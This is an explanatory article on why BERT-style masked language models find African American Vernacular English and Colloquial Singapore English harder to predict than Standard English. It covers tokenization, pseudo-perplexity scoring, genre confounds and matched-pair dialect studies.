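# Why masked language models find African American and Singapore English harder to predict than Standard English, and whether the tokenizer is to blame

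## Masked language models and the two dialects

A masked language model predicts missing words in a text from the words on both sides of each gap. Developers train it on a large collection of writing, and others then adapt it to tasks such as sorting documents or answering questions. The best-known example is Google's BERT. Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Inflections! Improving NLP for Non-Standard Englishes with Base-Inflection Encoding*, scored BERT on interviews in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and forum posts in Colloquial Singapore English (CSE, or Singlish), and it did worse on both than on Standard English. One possible cause, among others, is the tokenizer, which cuts text into units before the model processes it.

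### Predicting a hidden word

A masked language model learns to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. If "cup" is hidden in "She poured the milk into a cup and drank it", the words before the gap suggest a container, and "drank it" makes a bucket unlikely. The model gives every item in its vocabulary a probability, with a large share going to "glass" and "cup", very little to "bucket" and almost none to "Tuesday". After each guess, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have made "cup" more probable. After billions of words, the parameters reflect which words tend to occur together.

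Masked language models are trained to predict hidden words in a text, an exercise language teachers call a cloze test. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) adopted it to train a model that uses the context on both sides of a word. If the word weren't hidden, the model could simply copy it. GPT models avoid this problem by predicting each word only from what comes before it.

Before BERT processes a text, its tokenizer, WordPiece, splits the text into tokens from a fixed list of 30,000 words and word pieces. If a word is not on the list, WordPiece breaks it into smaller pieces that are.

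Training then selects 15% of the tokens at random for prediction. It replaces 80% of these with a blank marker. It changes each of the others to a random token or leaves it alone, because the texts BERT is later used on contain no blanks.

Tan and colleagues tested BERT-base, the smaller of BERT's two sizes, which has about 110 million parameters. It learned them from 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and 800 million words of BookCorpus, a collection of books. About three-quarters of its pretraining data was therefore encyclopedia prose, and Devlin and colleagues kept only the running text of the articles, without lists, tables or headers. Researchers compare texts by perplexity, which rises as the model gives less probability to the masked words. High perplexity on a dialect means that BERT's training did not prepare it for that dialect's word choices.

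### African American Vernacular English

Some African Americans speak AAVE as their native variety, and others as a second one. It varies by region but has a shared core. Linguists also call it African American English or African American Language. ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, an online guide that illustrates each feature with recordings, uses the latter name. The guide describes all language varieties as "systematic and rule governed", and the features most relevant here fit that description.

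The verb "be" is the clearest case. AAVE has a habitual "be", which marks something that happens from time to time, as in a recorded speaker's "they be bothering you while you try and do your work". "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, and leaves open whether she is singing now. The *Survey chapter* on African American English in the Atlas of Pidgin and Creole Language Structures (APiCS) reports that speakers accept "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" but reject the same sentence about a single pool. A single pool stays in one place, so its location does not recur, whereas different pools can be found behind choir stands in one church after another.

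In other contexts, AAVE speakers omit "be". "He nice" and "You going to want to get your coat" are both complete sentences. But according to ORAAL, speakers can't omit "am", so they could not say "I coming over". If they were dropping words out of carelessness, they would drop "am" too.

The possessive "-s" is also optional, since word order already shows who owns what: "We coming to my grandmother house". Tan and colleagues quote an AAVE sentence from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL) that has two missing possessives in a row and "was" where Standard English requires "were": "I dreamed about we was over my uh, father mother house". Linguists call this use of "was" levelling, because the verb keeps one form for every subject instead of changing between "I was" and "we were". Another speaker in the corpus says of a boy that "he was tryna be tricky, pretend like he don't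 do nothing". Here "tryna" is "trying to" as pronounced, "don't" stays the same after "he", and the second negative reinforces the first instead of cancelling it.

All of these sentences keep the subject-verb-object order of other American English, and nearly all of their words are in any English dictionary.

### Colloquial Singapore English

CSE is further from Standard English. It grew out of contact between English and the other languages of Singapore, mainly Malay and Chinese languages such as Hokkien and Cantonese, with some Tamil. Singaporeans write it as well as speak it, especially in text messages and on web forums. Politicians have campaigned against it as "broken English". In *Singlish Where Got Rules One?* (roughly, "Singlish has rules?!"), Chow and Bond (2022) wrote CSE's grammar down as a computer program, partly to answer those politicians.

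CSE verbs and nouns often appear without endings. Tan and colleagues quote a forum user who writes "I have try it already, but no solutions appear", with "try" for "tried". A noun can also drop its plural ending after a plural word like "those", but a plural noun can't follow a singular word like "that". "Those atas school all so expensive one!" is good CSE ("atas" means prestigious, and the final "one" adds emphasis), whereas "That schools so expensive" is not.

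Linguists have argued over whether the missing verb endings follow any rule. A common example is "how the benefactor appear in the first and last part", from a discussion of *Great Expectations*. Earlier work treated "appear" and "appears" as free variation, meaning that speakers use either form indifferently. Lee (2021), in *No agreement*, disputes this. According to the abstract of the full article, which UConn Linguistics' *Lee* (2022) reprints, speakers use the bare form only with a specific subject, and not in a clause that depends on a verb like "regret". Lee concludes that the subject in such sentences is a topic, a phrase that announces what the sentence is about. If that is right, the missing "-s" reflects a different sentence structure. Not every odd ending in a forum post will have such an explanation, though. "How do time machine works??", which Tan and colleagues also quote,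 adds an "-s" where Standard English has none, and it may be a slip.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Dependencies Parsing for Colloquial Singaporean English*, annotated the grammar of 1,200 forum sentences and found that many state the topic first and then comment on it, often in the order object, subject, verb. One begins with the place, "Inside tent". CSE speakers also often omit the verb "to be", as well as subjects and objects that are clear from context.

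CSE also differs in vocabulary. It borrows freely from other languages, as with the Hokkien "kiasu", which means very anxious not to miss an opportunity. It also has short particles that end a sentence and show the speaker's attitude, and Tan and colleagues mention "lah", "lor" and "hor". *Disentangling Singlish Discourse Particles with Task-Driven Representation* (Foo and Ng, 2024) lists friendliness and hostility among the uses of "lah", while "hor" softens a remark or asks the listener to agree. Particles can be combined, as in the text message "U're not going to pang seh me lah hor?", whose writer wants assurance that the other person will not desert them. Their order is fixed. Chow and Bond sort them into four classes by position, and a sentence can end with "one lah" but never with "lah one".

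### Four kinds of difference

BERT's tokenizer splits text at spaces and punctuation marks, then looks up each word separately. It therefore helps to sort the features of the two dialects by how much each one shows in the spelling of a single word.

| Kind of difference | AAVE | CSE | What reaches the tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | "tryna" for "trying to" | "oso" for "also" | A string of letters that is rare in Standard text |
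| Vocabulary | "Sue nem" (Sue and the others) | "kiasu", "lah", "hor" | Usually a rare string, sometimes a familiar one with a new meaning |
| Inflection | "we was", "father mother house" | "have try", "those school" | An ordinary word in a form that its neighbours do not call for |
| Syntax | "I be over with my friends", "He nice" | Topic first, no "to be" | Ordinary words throughout |

In the bottom row, the tokenizer isn't a problem. "I be over with my friends", another CORAAL sentence, consists of six very common English words, and WordPiece keeps each one whole. If BERT gives "be" a low probability there, the difficulty is in the prediction. Leaving out inflections can even reduce the number of tokens. "Father's mother's house" is seven tokens in BERT, because each apostrophe and each "s" counts separately, while "father mother house" is three.

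A familiar string can also mislead. In "I buay tank" ("I can't stand it"), "tank" does not mean a vehicle or container, but when Chow and Bond ran the sentence through an existing computer grammar of Standard English, it analysed "tank" as the ordinary noun. To estimate how much an English grammar misses apart from vocabulary, they took 30 CSE sentences, added their words to both the English grammar and their own Singlish one wherever a suitable word class existed, and counted correct analyses. The English grammar got 14 right and the Singlish grammar 21. The sample is small, but the gap comes mostly from rules of sentence structure, which changing a list of words would not supply.

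### Who bears the cost

The problem affects people who write in these dialects whenever software has to interpret their text. Wang and colleagues trained a program on English web text to label each word as a noun, verb and so on. It mislabelled about one word in twenty on new English text and nearly one in five on CSE. Other software relies on such labels to extract information from text, so mislabelled words can lead to errors there too.

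BERTScore rates machine-written text by using a pretrained model to compare it with a reference text. Tan and colleagues warn, though they do not measure the effect, that a bias in the pretrained model could spread through metrics like this to systems built later, since developers keep the versions that score well.

High perplexity is weaker evidence of harm than a wrong label. Tan and colleagues used perplexity as a stand-in because few datasets exist for testing tasks such as question answering in AAVE or CSE. A model can assign a low probability to "we was moving" and still process the sentence correctly, much as human readers can understand wording they don't expect.

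### What could explain the gap

The tokenizer is an obvious possible cause because WordPiece's 30,000-token vocabulary comes from mostly Standard English text. Words like "tryna" and "kiasu" were unlikely to be included, so the tokenizer splits them into fragments, which give the model less information than whole words would. If this is the main cause, changing the tokenizer should shrink the gap even when the training text stays the same.

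The pretraining data could produce the same gap even with a faultless tokenizer. A model that has seldom seen "lah" at the end of a sentence, or "be" after "I", will give them low probability there even if the tokenizer handles them well. If so, more dialect text in training should help, whatever the tokenizer. Tan and colleagues suggest that the data partly explains why AAVE scored so much better than CSE. BookCorpus came from Smashwords, which also publishes African American fiction, so BERT may already have seen some AAVE, though they did not check this. Their other explanation is that AAVE is closer to Standard English. The effects of the tokenizer and the data are hard to separate by observation, because a word that is rare in the text used to build the tokenizer will usually be rare in the pretraining text too. Separating them takes an experiment that changes one and holds the other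 fixed.

Differences in genre may also explain the gap. The AAVE sample is transcribed conversation, including "uh". The CSE sample comes from a forum section where people ask for help with their computers, and it is full of phrases like "after fresh installed the Win 10 Pro". The Standard English sample comes from Wikipedia and BookCorpus, the same sources that BERT trained on. Transcribed conversation or tech-support posts from speakers of other kinds of English would probably score worse than Wikipedia too. The CSE sentences were also selected for being improbable. Wang and colleagues ranked 58,310 forum sentences by their probability under a language model trained on news-agency text and kept the 10,000 least probable. Under that model, the words in these sentences were on average ten times less probable than those in ordinary English web text, but the selection itself caused some of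 that difference. The usual remedy is to compare matched pairs, two texts with the same meaning in dialect and in Standard English.

Perplexity is an average that researchers can take per word or per token, and this choice alone can create or hide a difference. For the same model and CSE posts, the perplexity that Tan and colleagues report drops by nearly half when they divide by tokens instead of words.

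## How perplexity is calculated for a masked model

Perplexity is simplest to calculate for a model like GPT, which predicts each token from the tokens before it. Researchers take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next and convert it to a negative logarithm, called surprisal. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, one with probability 1/10 has 2.3, and one with probability 1/1,000 has 6.9. For a text of N tokens, perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal:

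$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

The exponential undoes the logarithm, so perplexity can be read as a number of equally likely options. If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10, the same as for a model that picks at random among ten tokens.

By the chain rule, the probabilities in this formula multiply to give the probability of the whole text. For example, the probability of "San Francisco" is the probability of "San" times the probability of "Francisco" after "San". Multiplying a masked model's probabilities does not give the probability of the text.

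### Why BERT gives no sentence probability

*Masked Language Model Scoring* (Salazar, Liang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with the same example, "San Francisco." GPT-2, a left-to-right model, gives "San" a surprisal of 7.749, since a text could begin with almost anything, and "Francisco" only 0.944 after it. The sum is 8.693, or a probability of about 1 in 6,000. RoBERTa, a masked model much like BERT, predicts "San" with "Francisco" visible and "Francisco" with "San" visible. The surprisals are 0.006 and 1.000, and the two probabilities multiply to 37%, which is far too high for the probability of the whole text. Each word makes the other easy to predict, so neither prediction reflects how unlikely the text was to mention the city.

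Turning such products into real probabilities would require dividing them by their sum over every possible sequence of the same length. BERT's 30,000-token vocabulary allows about 6 × 10⁴⁴ sequences of ten tokens, too many to sum. Salazar and colleagues add that the resulting distribution would not agree with BERT's predictions for single tokens.

Another option is to hide the target token and everything to its right, so that BERT predicts each token from the left context alone, as GPT does. *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) tested this on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 pairs of nearly identical English sentences. Only one sentence in each pair is acceptable, and a model gets the pair right if it scores that sentence higher. BERT-base got 58.7% of pairs right this way, compared with 84.2% when it could use the context on both sides. Guessing would get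 50%. BERT's training hid only 15% of the tokens at a time, so it was rarely trained to predict a word from only the words before it.

### Pseudo-log-likelihood and pseudo-perplexity

Salazar and colleagues therefore keep the two-sided predictions and add them up, without treating the result as a probability. They make one copy of the sentence for each of its tokens, hide a different token in each copy, and record the log-probability that the model gives the hidden one. The sum is the pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL) of the sentence W:

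$$\mathrm{PLL}(W) = \sum_{t=1}^{|W|}\log P_{\mathrm{MLM}}(w_t \mid W_{\setminus t})$$

Here $W_{\setminus t}$ means every token of the sentence except the one at position t. BERT's markers for the start and end of a text do not count. PLL is a reasonable score because training a model to fill in blanks amounts to raising the PLL of the training text.

Pseudo-perplexity (pPPL) applies the usual exponential to the average over a collection of sentences with N tokens in total:

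$$\mathrm{pPPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{W}\mathrm{PLL}(W)\right)$$

The measure does respond to grammar. BERT-base had a pPPL of 59.2 on the acceptable sentences in BLiMP and 111.2 on the unacceptable ones.

A model's pPPL also gives some indication of how useful the model will be. Salazar and colleagues had seven masked models choose among candidate transcripts of audiobook recordings, and a lower pPPL on the correct transcripts was associated with fewer errors. The model with the highest pPPL, 24.18 per word, got 5.41% of words wrong, and the one with the lowest, 6.63, got 4.58% wrong. This gives some support to Tan and colleagues' use of perplexity as a stand-in for task performance. But it compares different models on the same text, whereas the dialect question compares one model on different texts.

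Differences in perplexity between texts can come from formatting. The audiobook transcripts have no capital letters or punctuation. The pPPL of 24.18 is for the cased version of BERT-base, which distinguishes capitals. The uncased version, which ignores them, had a pPPL of 17.49 on the same transcripts. For the cased version, surprisal jumped at the first word, where a capital would normally appear. For all the masked models, it also jumped at the last word of each transcript, partly because the recordings break at pauses and not at the ends of sentences. Tan and colleagues used the cased version, so formatting may have raised the perplexity of the AAVE transcripts too.

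### Hiding 15% of the tokens at once

Full PLL is slow because the model has to process every sentence once per token. Tan and colleagues' CSE posts contain 45.8 million words on 2.2 million lines, so scoring them this way would take at least 45.8 million passes through BERT. They used a faster version, which hides a random 15% of the tokens in a sentence at once and adds up the log-probabilities of only those tokens. This takes one pass per line, about a twentieth of the work.

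The total then covers only about 15% of the text, so dividing it by the full length would make any model look better than it is. If the average surprisal is 2, the perplexity should be e², or 7.4, but dividing by the full length gives e^0.3, or 1.35. Tan and colleagues correct for this by scaling with the masking probability, which in effect divides the total by 15% of the length.

Choosing tokens at random adds noise. Tan and colleagues compared one random masking per sentence with the average of five and found no significant difference, probably because their samples were so large. But averaging can't remove the systematic difference between random masking and full PLL. Random masking hides several tokens at once, so each prediction has less context and surprisal should usually be somewhat higher. A pPPL from random masking is therefore not directly comparable to one from full PLL.

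### Per token or per word

N in these formulas is a number of tokens, so it depends on the tokenizer. The sentence "She lost the souvenir" has four words but six tokens, because BERT's tokenizer splits "souvenir" into "so", "##uven" and "##ir", where "##" marks a piece that continues a word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the surprisals are 3 for "She", 4 for "lost", 0.6 for "the", and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 for the three pieces of "souvenir". The total is 8.

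- Divided by six tokens, the average is 1.33 and the perplexity is 3.8.
- Divided by four words, the average is 2 and the perplexity is 7.4.

The model and its predictions are the same in both cases. The per-word figure equals the per-token figure raised to the power of the number of tokens per word, here 1.5. Two texts with the same per-token perplexity will therefore have different per-word perplexities if the tokenizer splits one into more tokens per word. These two ways of counting are how Tan and colleagues can report both 92.58 and 49.10 for the same model on the same CSE posts.

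Splitting a word into more pieces usually lowers its average surprisal per token, because the last pieces are easy to predict from the first. *BEAR* (2024), a test of factual knowledge in language models, gives the example of "souvenir", which is split into "so", "##uven" and "##ir". The last piece has almost no surprisal after the other two, so "souvenir" can have a lower average than the single token "gift" even when "gift" is the likelier word. In *BEAR*'s experiments, adding up the surprisals worked better than averaging them.

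For this reason, Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a widely used software library, warns that tokenization directly affects perplexity. Salazar and colleagues consider per-token pPPLs comparable only between models with the same vocabulary, and suggest dividing by words when the vocabularies differ. When BERT is tested on two dialects, the vocabulary is the same, but per-token scores may still not be comparable because BERT's tokenizer can split the words of one dialect into many more tokens than those of the other.

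The choice of denominator can change the results a lot. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian counterpart of BLiMP, scored the same masked predictions in several ways. A small model trained on captions got 72.2% of pairs right when scores were divided by the number of tokens, and 59.9% when they were divided by the number of words. With ten times as much training text, the figures were 78.1% and 75.4%.

Dividing by words suits the dialect question better, because the number of words depends on the writer and not on the tokenizer. But it can make a dialect look harder to predict when the dialect leaves out an easy word. Suppose that the surprisals in "He is nice" are 2, 0.1 and 3. The average is 1.7 and the perplexity 5.5. If an AAVE speaker says "He nice" and the model predicts the two remaining words exactly as well, the total falls from 5.1 to 5. The average rises to 2.5, because it no longer includes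 the low surprisal of "is", and the perplexity rises to 12.2. Comparing the totals for a matched pair avoids this problem but favours whichever text is shorter.

Preprocessing can also change the word count. Tan and colleagues' method, Base-Inflection Encoding (BITE), adds symbols to the text, and they count these symbols as words, which makes the denominator larger.

### Why split words look too easy

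In the invented example, the three pieces of "souvenir" have a combined surprisal of only 0.4, far less than "lost" has alone, even though few people would predict "souvenir" after "She lost the". Kauf and Ivanova found that PLL regularly underestimates the surprisal of words outside BERT's vocabulary. When the calculation hides "so", the pieces "##uven" and "##ir" are still visible, and hardly any other English word ends that way. The other two pieces are also easy to predict from the pieces around them, just as each word in "San Francisco" is easy to predict from the other.

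*BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) reports that pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL) scoring makes "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious" about ten million times likelier than "super".

Kauf and Ivanova's correction, which they call PLL-word-l2r (for "left to right"), hides the target piece and all later pieces of the same word. If $s_{w,t}$ is piece t of word w in the sentence S, the score is

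$$\mathrm{PLL}_{\mathrm{l2r}}(S) = \sum_{w}\sum_{t}\log P_{\mathrm{MLM}}\left(s_{w,t} \mid S_{\setminus s_{w,t'\geq t}}\right)$$

They also tried hiding the whole word for every prediction. The three scores differ in which other pieces of "souvenir" are visible:

| Piece to predict | Original PLL | Corrected score | Whole word hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | "##uven", "##ir" | none | none |
| "##uven" | "so", "##ir" | "so" | none |
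| "##ir" | "so", "##uven" | "so", "##uven" | none |

The corrected score applies the chain rule inside the word and keeps BERT's two-sided context everywhere else. BERT now has to predict "So" from "She lost the" alone. If the surprisal of "So" is 7 and the other two pieces have surprisals of 1.2 and 0.2, the sentence's total doubles from 8 to 16, and its perplexity per word rises from 7.4 to 54.6.

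Kauf and Ivanova tested the scores on 782 pairs of short, simple sentences such as "The traveler lost the souvenir". BERT's tokenizer splits 19.6% of the words in them. A longer sentence should usually be less probable, since it contains more words that could have been different. Under the original PLL, however, sentences with more tokens tended to look more probable. With the corrected score they tended to look less probable, as they do with GPT-2's ordinary probabilities.

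One test put single words into the neutral sentence "My word is ..." and compared their scores with word counts from Google's collection of digitized books. Common words should score higher than rare ones. The original pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL) score gave rare words far too much probability, while the corrected score tracked frequency much more closely. Hiding the whole word worked less well than the corrected score, apparently because it scores words split into several tokens too low, since BERT then has to predict "##ir" without seeing the start of the word. The corrected score also agreed much better with GPT-2's probabilities for the same sentences.

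The gains on BLiMP were small. BERT-base rose from 84.2% to 84.7%, BERT-large from 84.8% to 85.0%, RoBERTa-base from 85.4% to 86.7% and RoBERTa-large from 86.5% to 87.5%. Most pairs in BLiMP differ by a single word, so the distortion often affects both sentences equally and cancels out. The distortion was also smaller in ordinary text, where fewer words are split. BERT splits 8% of the words in both the audiobook transcripts and the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American prose.

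The correction is incomplete and still favours split words. Three blanks in a row leave room for exactly three tokens, so when BERT predicts "so", the first token of "souvenir", it doesn't have to weigh "souvenir" against a single-token word like "gift". Kauf and Ivanova acknowledge this limit. Researchers continue to use both versions. For example, *CardioLM* (2026), a set of language models for cardiology, scores every document with each.

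### What the distortion does to dialect words

BERT's tokenizer splits many dialect words, and this can lower the perplexity of dialect text rather than raise it. Suppose the tokenizer breaks "kiasu" into three pieces, and BERT can predict each piece from the other two. If the total is divided by the number of words, "kiasu" adds one word to the denominator and almost nothing to the total, so the sentence looks easier than it would with an ordinary word. Dividing by tokens lowers the average further, because "kiasu" then counts as three easy items.

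Random masking removes only part of the effect. If each token has a 15% chance of being hidden, when one piece of a three-piece word is hidden, the other two are both visible about 72% of the time (0.85 × 0.85). Tan and colleagues' scores therefore largely share the distortion that Kauf and Ivanova described three years later.

How much the visible pieces of a split word help BERT predict the masked piece depends on the pretraining data. "Souvenir" is rare enough to be missing from the vocabulary but common enough in Wikipedia and novels for BERT to have learned which pieces go together. If BERT almost never met a Hokkien loanword in training, the visible pieces may not help, and a word split into three pieces then requires three hard predictions. Splitting could therefore lower the measured perplexity of "tryna", which turns up in American fiction, while raising that of "kiasu". A dialect's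 pPPL alone doesn't show whether splitting raised or lowered it, or how much the tokenizer contributed.

### Scoring only one way of splitting a text

All of these scores also assume that a text has just one tokenization, but a vocabulary usually allows many. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vocabulary containing "a", "ab", "b", "c", "ca" and "cab". It can produce "cab" in four ways: whole, as "ca" and "b", as "c" and "ab", or letter by letter. A left-to-right model gives each version some probability, and the true probability of the string is the sum. Scoring only the tokenizer's default version leaves out the others, so it always somewhat underestimates the text's probability.

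Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, argued that ignoring a text's other possible tokenizations could hurt most on text unlike the training data. Chirkova and colleagues measured the effect for GPT-2 and BLOOM, a multilingual model. Because there are too many tokenizations to add up, they estimated the sum from 30 samples per passage. The log-score improved by less than 0.5% on most kinds of text. It improved by 1.56% for GPT-2 and 1.32% for BLOOM on Twitter posts, and by 1.99% for GPT-2 but only 0.23% for BLOOM on transcribed White House speeches.

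Of these, Twitter posts and transcribed speech are most like forum posts and interviews, so the error is probably larger for the dialect samples than for Wikipedia. It is still small, since a 1.56% improvement in the log-score would lower a perplexity of 90 to about 84. Masked models may behave differently, because Chirkova and colleagues tested only left-to-right models.

*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes a masked model whose training sums the probabilities of every way of splitting a hidden word. The model predicts the word from the words on both sides and works from left to right inside it, as Kauf and Ivanova's score does. BERT's training used a single split for each word, so this approach would require training a new model.

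## How large the measured gap is

As a baseline for their own preprocessing method, Tan and colleagues measured BERT's pseudo-perplexity per word with its ordinary WordPiece tokenizer. It was 7.72 on Standard English, 13.92 on AAVE (1.8 times as high) and 92.58 on CSE (12 times as high). But the three samples differ in much more than dialect.

### The samples and the scores

The AAVE sample comes from CORAAL's interviews with African Americans born between 1891 and 2005. Tan and colleagues kept only the interviewees' speech, removed the transcribers' notes and dropped lines of fewer than three words. The CSE sample comes from Infotech Clinics, the computer-help section of Singapore's HardwareZone forums, and they cleaned it in a similar way. The Standard English sample is much smaller and comes from Wikipedia and BookCorpus.

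Before scoring, they gave BERT some extra training on Wikipedia and BookCorpus, but not on either dialect corpus. They did the same for a second version, which had to learn their preprocessing.

| Sample | Words | pPPL per word | Ratio to Standard | Log difference | pPPL per token | Ratio to Standard | Log difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 252,153 | 7.72 | 1 | 0 | 6.34 | 1 | 0 |
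| AAVE | 1,144,803 | 13.92 | 1.8 | 0.59 | 12.90 | 2.0 | 0.71 |
| CSE | 45,803,898 | 92.58 | 12.0 | 2.48 | 49.10 | 7.7 | 2.05 |

The log difference is the average extra surprisal per word. For BERT it was 0.59 on AAVE compared with Standard English, so BERT typically gave the correct word a little over half as much probability. On CSE the difference was 2.48, which means the correct word typically got about a twelfth as much probability as in Standard English.

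Measuring per token instead of per word makes the AAVE gap larger and the CSE gap smaller, because the tokenizer splits words in the three samples at different rates. The two sets of scores imply about 1.03 tokens per word for AAVE, 1.11 for Standard English and 1.16 for CSE. The AAVE sample was harder for BERT to predict even though the tokenizer split its words less than Standard English words.

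Tan and colleagues also publish the total surprisal for each sample, which can be used to check the perplexities. For AAVE, dividing the total of 452,269 by 15% of the 1,144,803 words gives 2.634, and e^2.634 is 13.93, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. The Standard English figure also matches. For CSE, the printed total of 30,910,290 gives a perplexity of 89.9 instead of the published 92.58. The total printed for CSE with their preprocessing, 31,110,740, gives exactly 92.58, so the table probably has the two totals swapped. Even a perplexity of 89.9 would be more than 11 times the Standard English figure.

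The Standard English sample is small but still provides about 38,000 predictions at a masking rate of 15%, so chance is unlikely to explain much of either gap.

### Why CSE scored so much worse than AAVE

Tan and colleagues believe that AAVE's closeness to Standard English and its possible presence in BookCorpus both contributed, but they tested neither explanation.

The forum's topic may also matter. A post about a failed driver update is likely to contain product names, version numbers and error messages. A model trained on an encyclopedia and novels would have trouble predicting these, whatever the writer's dialect. The CSE sample has 253,326 distinct word forms, which probably include many such names as well as misspellings.

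The AAVE sample, on the other hand, may be unusually easy to predict. Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, had AAVE speakers rewrite texts from several sources in Standard English. On a scale from 0 to 100, the word overlap between the original and the rewritten version was 84 for CORAAL and 66 for tweets. Because they favoured texts with AAVE features when choosing what to rewrite, the average line of CORAAL is probably even closer to Standard English. BERT's perplexity might well be higher on AAVE that people type themselves.

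### How much genre alone can change

Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, measured how well RoBERTa predicted hidden tokens in several kinds of English text, none of them chosen for dialect. Its average surprisal per token was:

- 1.08 on news articles
- 1.19 on text similar to its pretraining data
- 1.32 on biomedical papers
- 1.63 on computer science papers
- 2.10 on Amazon reviews

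Loss per token was 0.91 higher on the reviews than on text similar to RoBERTa's pretraining data, which makes perplexity on the reviews about 2.5 times as high. This exceeds the 0.71 per token that Tan and colleagues found for AAVE, so the whole AAVE gap could come from comparing transcribed speech with edited prose.

Genre is less likely to explain all of the CSE gap, which at 2.05 per token is more than twice the gap for reviews, but it could still explain a good deal of it. BERT was pretrained only on books and Wikipedia, while RoBERTa's pretraining data also included news and web pages, so an unfamiliar genre might raise BERT's surprisal more than RoBERTa's.

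The reviews also show that text can be hard to predict even when its vocabulary is not unusual. Their most common words overlapped heavily with those of RoBERTa's pretraining data, much more than those of computer science papers did, yet the reviews had the highest surprisal. Training RoBERTa further on nearly 25 million reviews only reduced their surprisal from 2.10 to 1.93. The reviews are probably hard to predict partly because they are short, which leaves the model less context, and because people write them in many different ways. Interview lines and forum posts are short too, at just over 20 words on average.

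Interviews with speakers of other American dialects and a computer-help forum from another country would have been fairer comparisons, but Tan and colleagues used neither.

### Matched pairs

Matched pairs remove differences in topic and most differences in genre. Deas and colleagues collected 346 AAVE texts from tweets, Reddit posts and comments, CORAAL, hip-hop lyrics and focus groups in Harlem. Four AAVE speakers rewrote each text in Standard English, which the paper calls White Mainstream English, and tried to keep its meaning and tone.

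The researchers then hid a phrase in each version and measured each model's perplexity on the missing words, separately for noun phrases, verb phrases and randomly placed spans of about two words. They tested GPT-3, T5 and BART, but no model with BERT's design. T5 and BART use the text on both sides of a gap, as BERT does, but fill it in from left to right.

The published perplexities give these differences, where a positive number means that the AAVE version was harder:

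| Hidden phrase | T5 | BART | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random span | +3% | +9% | −9% |
| Noun phrase | +8% | +8% | +19% |
| Verb phrase | +13% | +29% | +39% |

AAVE was harder to predict in every case except GPT-3 on random spans. The gap was largest on verb phrases for all three models. Deas and colleagues suggest this is because AAVE has verb forms that Standard English lacks, such as the future "gone" in "I'm gone do it later". A random span often contains words that are the same in both versions, so only the surrounding text differs.

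In a separate task, the researchers asked models to translate AAVE into Standard English. The models usually handled "ain't", double negatives and habitual "be" correctly. They made mistakes with two ordinary words that a tokenizer keeps whole, "been" for the remote past and "it" in sentences like "It used to be broken controllers", which means "There used to be broken controllers".

These gaps are much smaller than the 80% gap that Tan and colleagues found between AAVE and Standard English. The two sets of numbers are not directly comparable, though, because the studies used different models and hid words differently. BART's perplexity on verb phrases was about 3,900 for AAVE and 3,000 for Standard English, far above anything in Tan and colleagues' results. The rewritten versions may also be tidier than what the original speakers would have said in Standard English, and so easier to predict.

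*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found larger gaps in left-to-right models. On matched pairs, perplexity was up to 3.1 times as high on AAVE as on Standard English, and up to 4.9 times as high on Singapore English. The study used BERT only for its tokenizer. There appear to be no published dialect measurements for masked language models released since 2024, such as ModernBERT, an updated version of BERT's design, so the evidence on how well masked models predict dialect text comes from older models.

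### Accuracy on dialect text

Test sets in AAVE are scarce, so Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022) made one in *VALUE* by rewriting GLUE, a widely used collection of English tests. They applied 11 rules for AAVE grammar, which include dropping "is" and "are", doubling a negative and removing a possessive "-s". They also replaced words using a list of 1,988 pairs, such as "sista" for "sister", drawn mostly from tweets. AAVE speakers in Atlanta checked 2,556 rewritten sentences. For each of the ten grammar rules they checked, a majority accepted between 91% and 98% of the changes.

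*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to 189 grammatical features and 50 dialects, including CSE. The features come from a database in which linguists recorded how common each one is in each variety of English. Multi-VALUE applies a dialect's obligatory features every time, its rare ones 30% of the time, and those in between 60% of the time.

The scores below are for models trained on the tasks in Standard English only. The first two rows come from Multi-VALUE and measure how closely the model's answers match the correct ones. The other rows come from VALUE and show the percentage of correct answers.

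| Task | Model | Standard English | AAVE | CSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a series of questions about a passage | BERT | 77.2 | 71.2 | 61.5 |
| Answering a series of questions about a passage | RoBERTa | 81.8 | 76.6 | 68.8 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | RoBERTa | 83.6 | 82.8 | not tested |
| Judging whether a sentence answers a question | RoBERTa | 92.8 | 91.4 | not tested |
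| Judging whether two questions mean the same | RoBERTa | 90.9 | 89.5 | not tested |
| Judging whether a film review is positive | RoBERTa | 94.6 | 92.4 | not tested |

BERT scored 6 points lower on AAVE questions than on Standard English questions, and nearly 16 points lower on CSE questions. The published table gives the CSE drop as 25.4%, which is relative to the CSE score. Relative to the Standard English score, the drop is 20%.

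On the VALUE tasks, RoBERTa scored only about one or two points lower on AAVE than on Standard English. It scored slightly lower still on a smaller set of sentences that AAVE speakers had either approved or rewritten. RoBERTa gained 1.4 points on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, but RTE has only about 2,500 training examples and its scores vary a lot.

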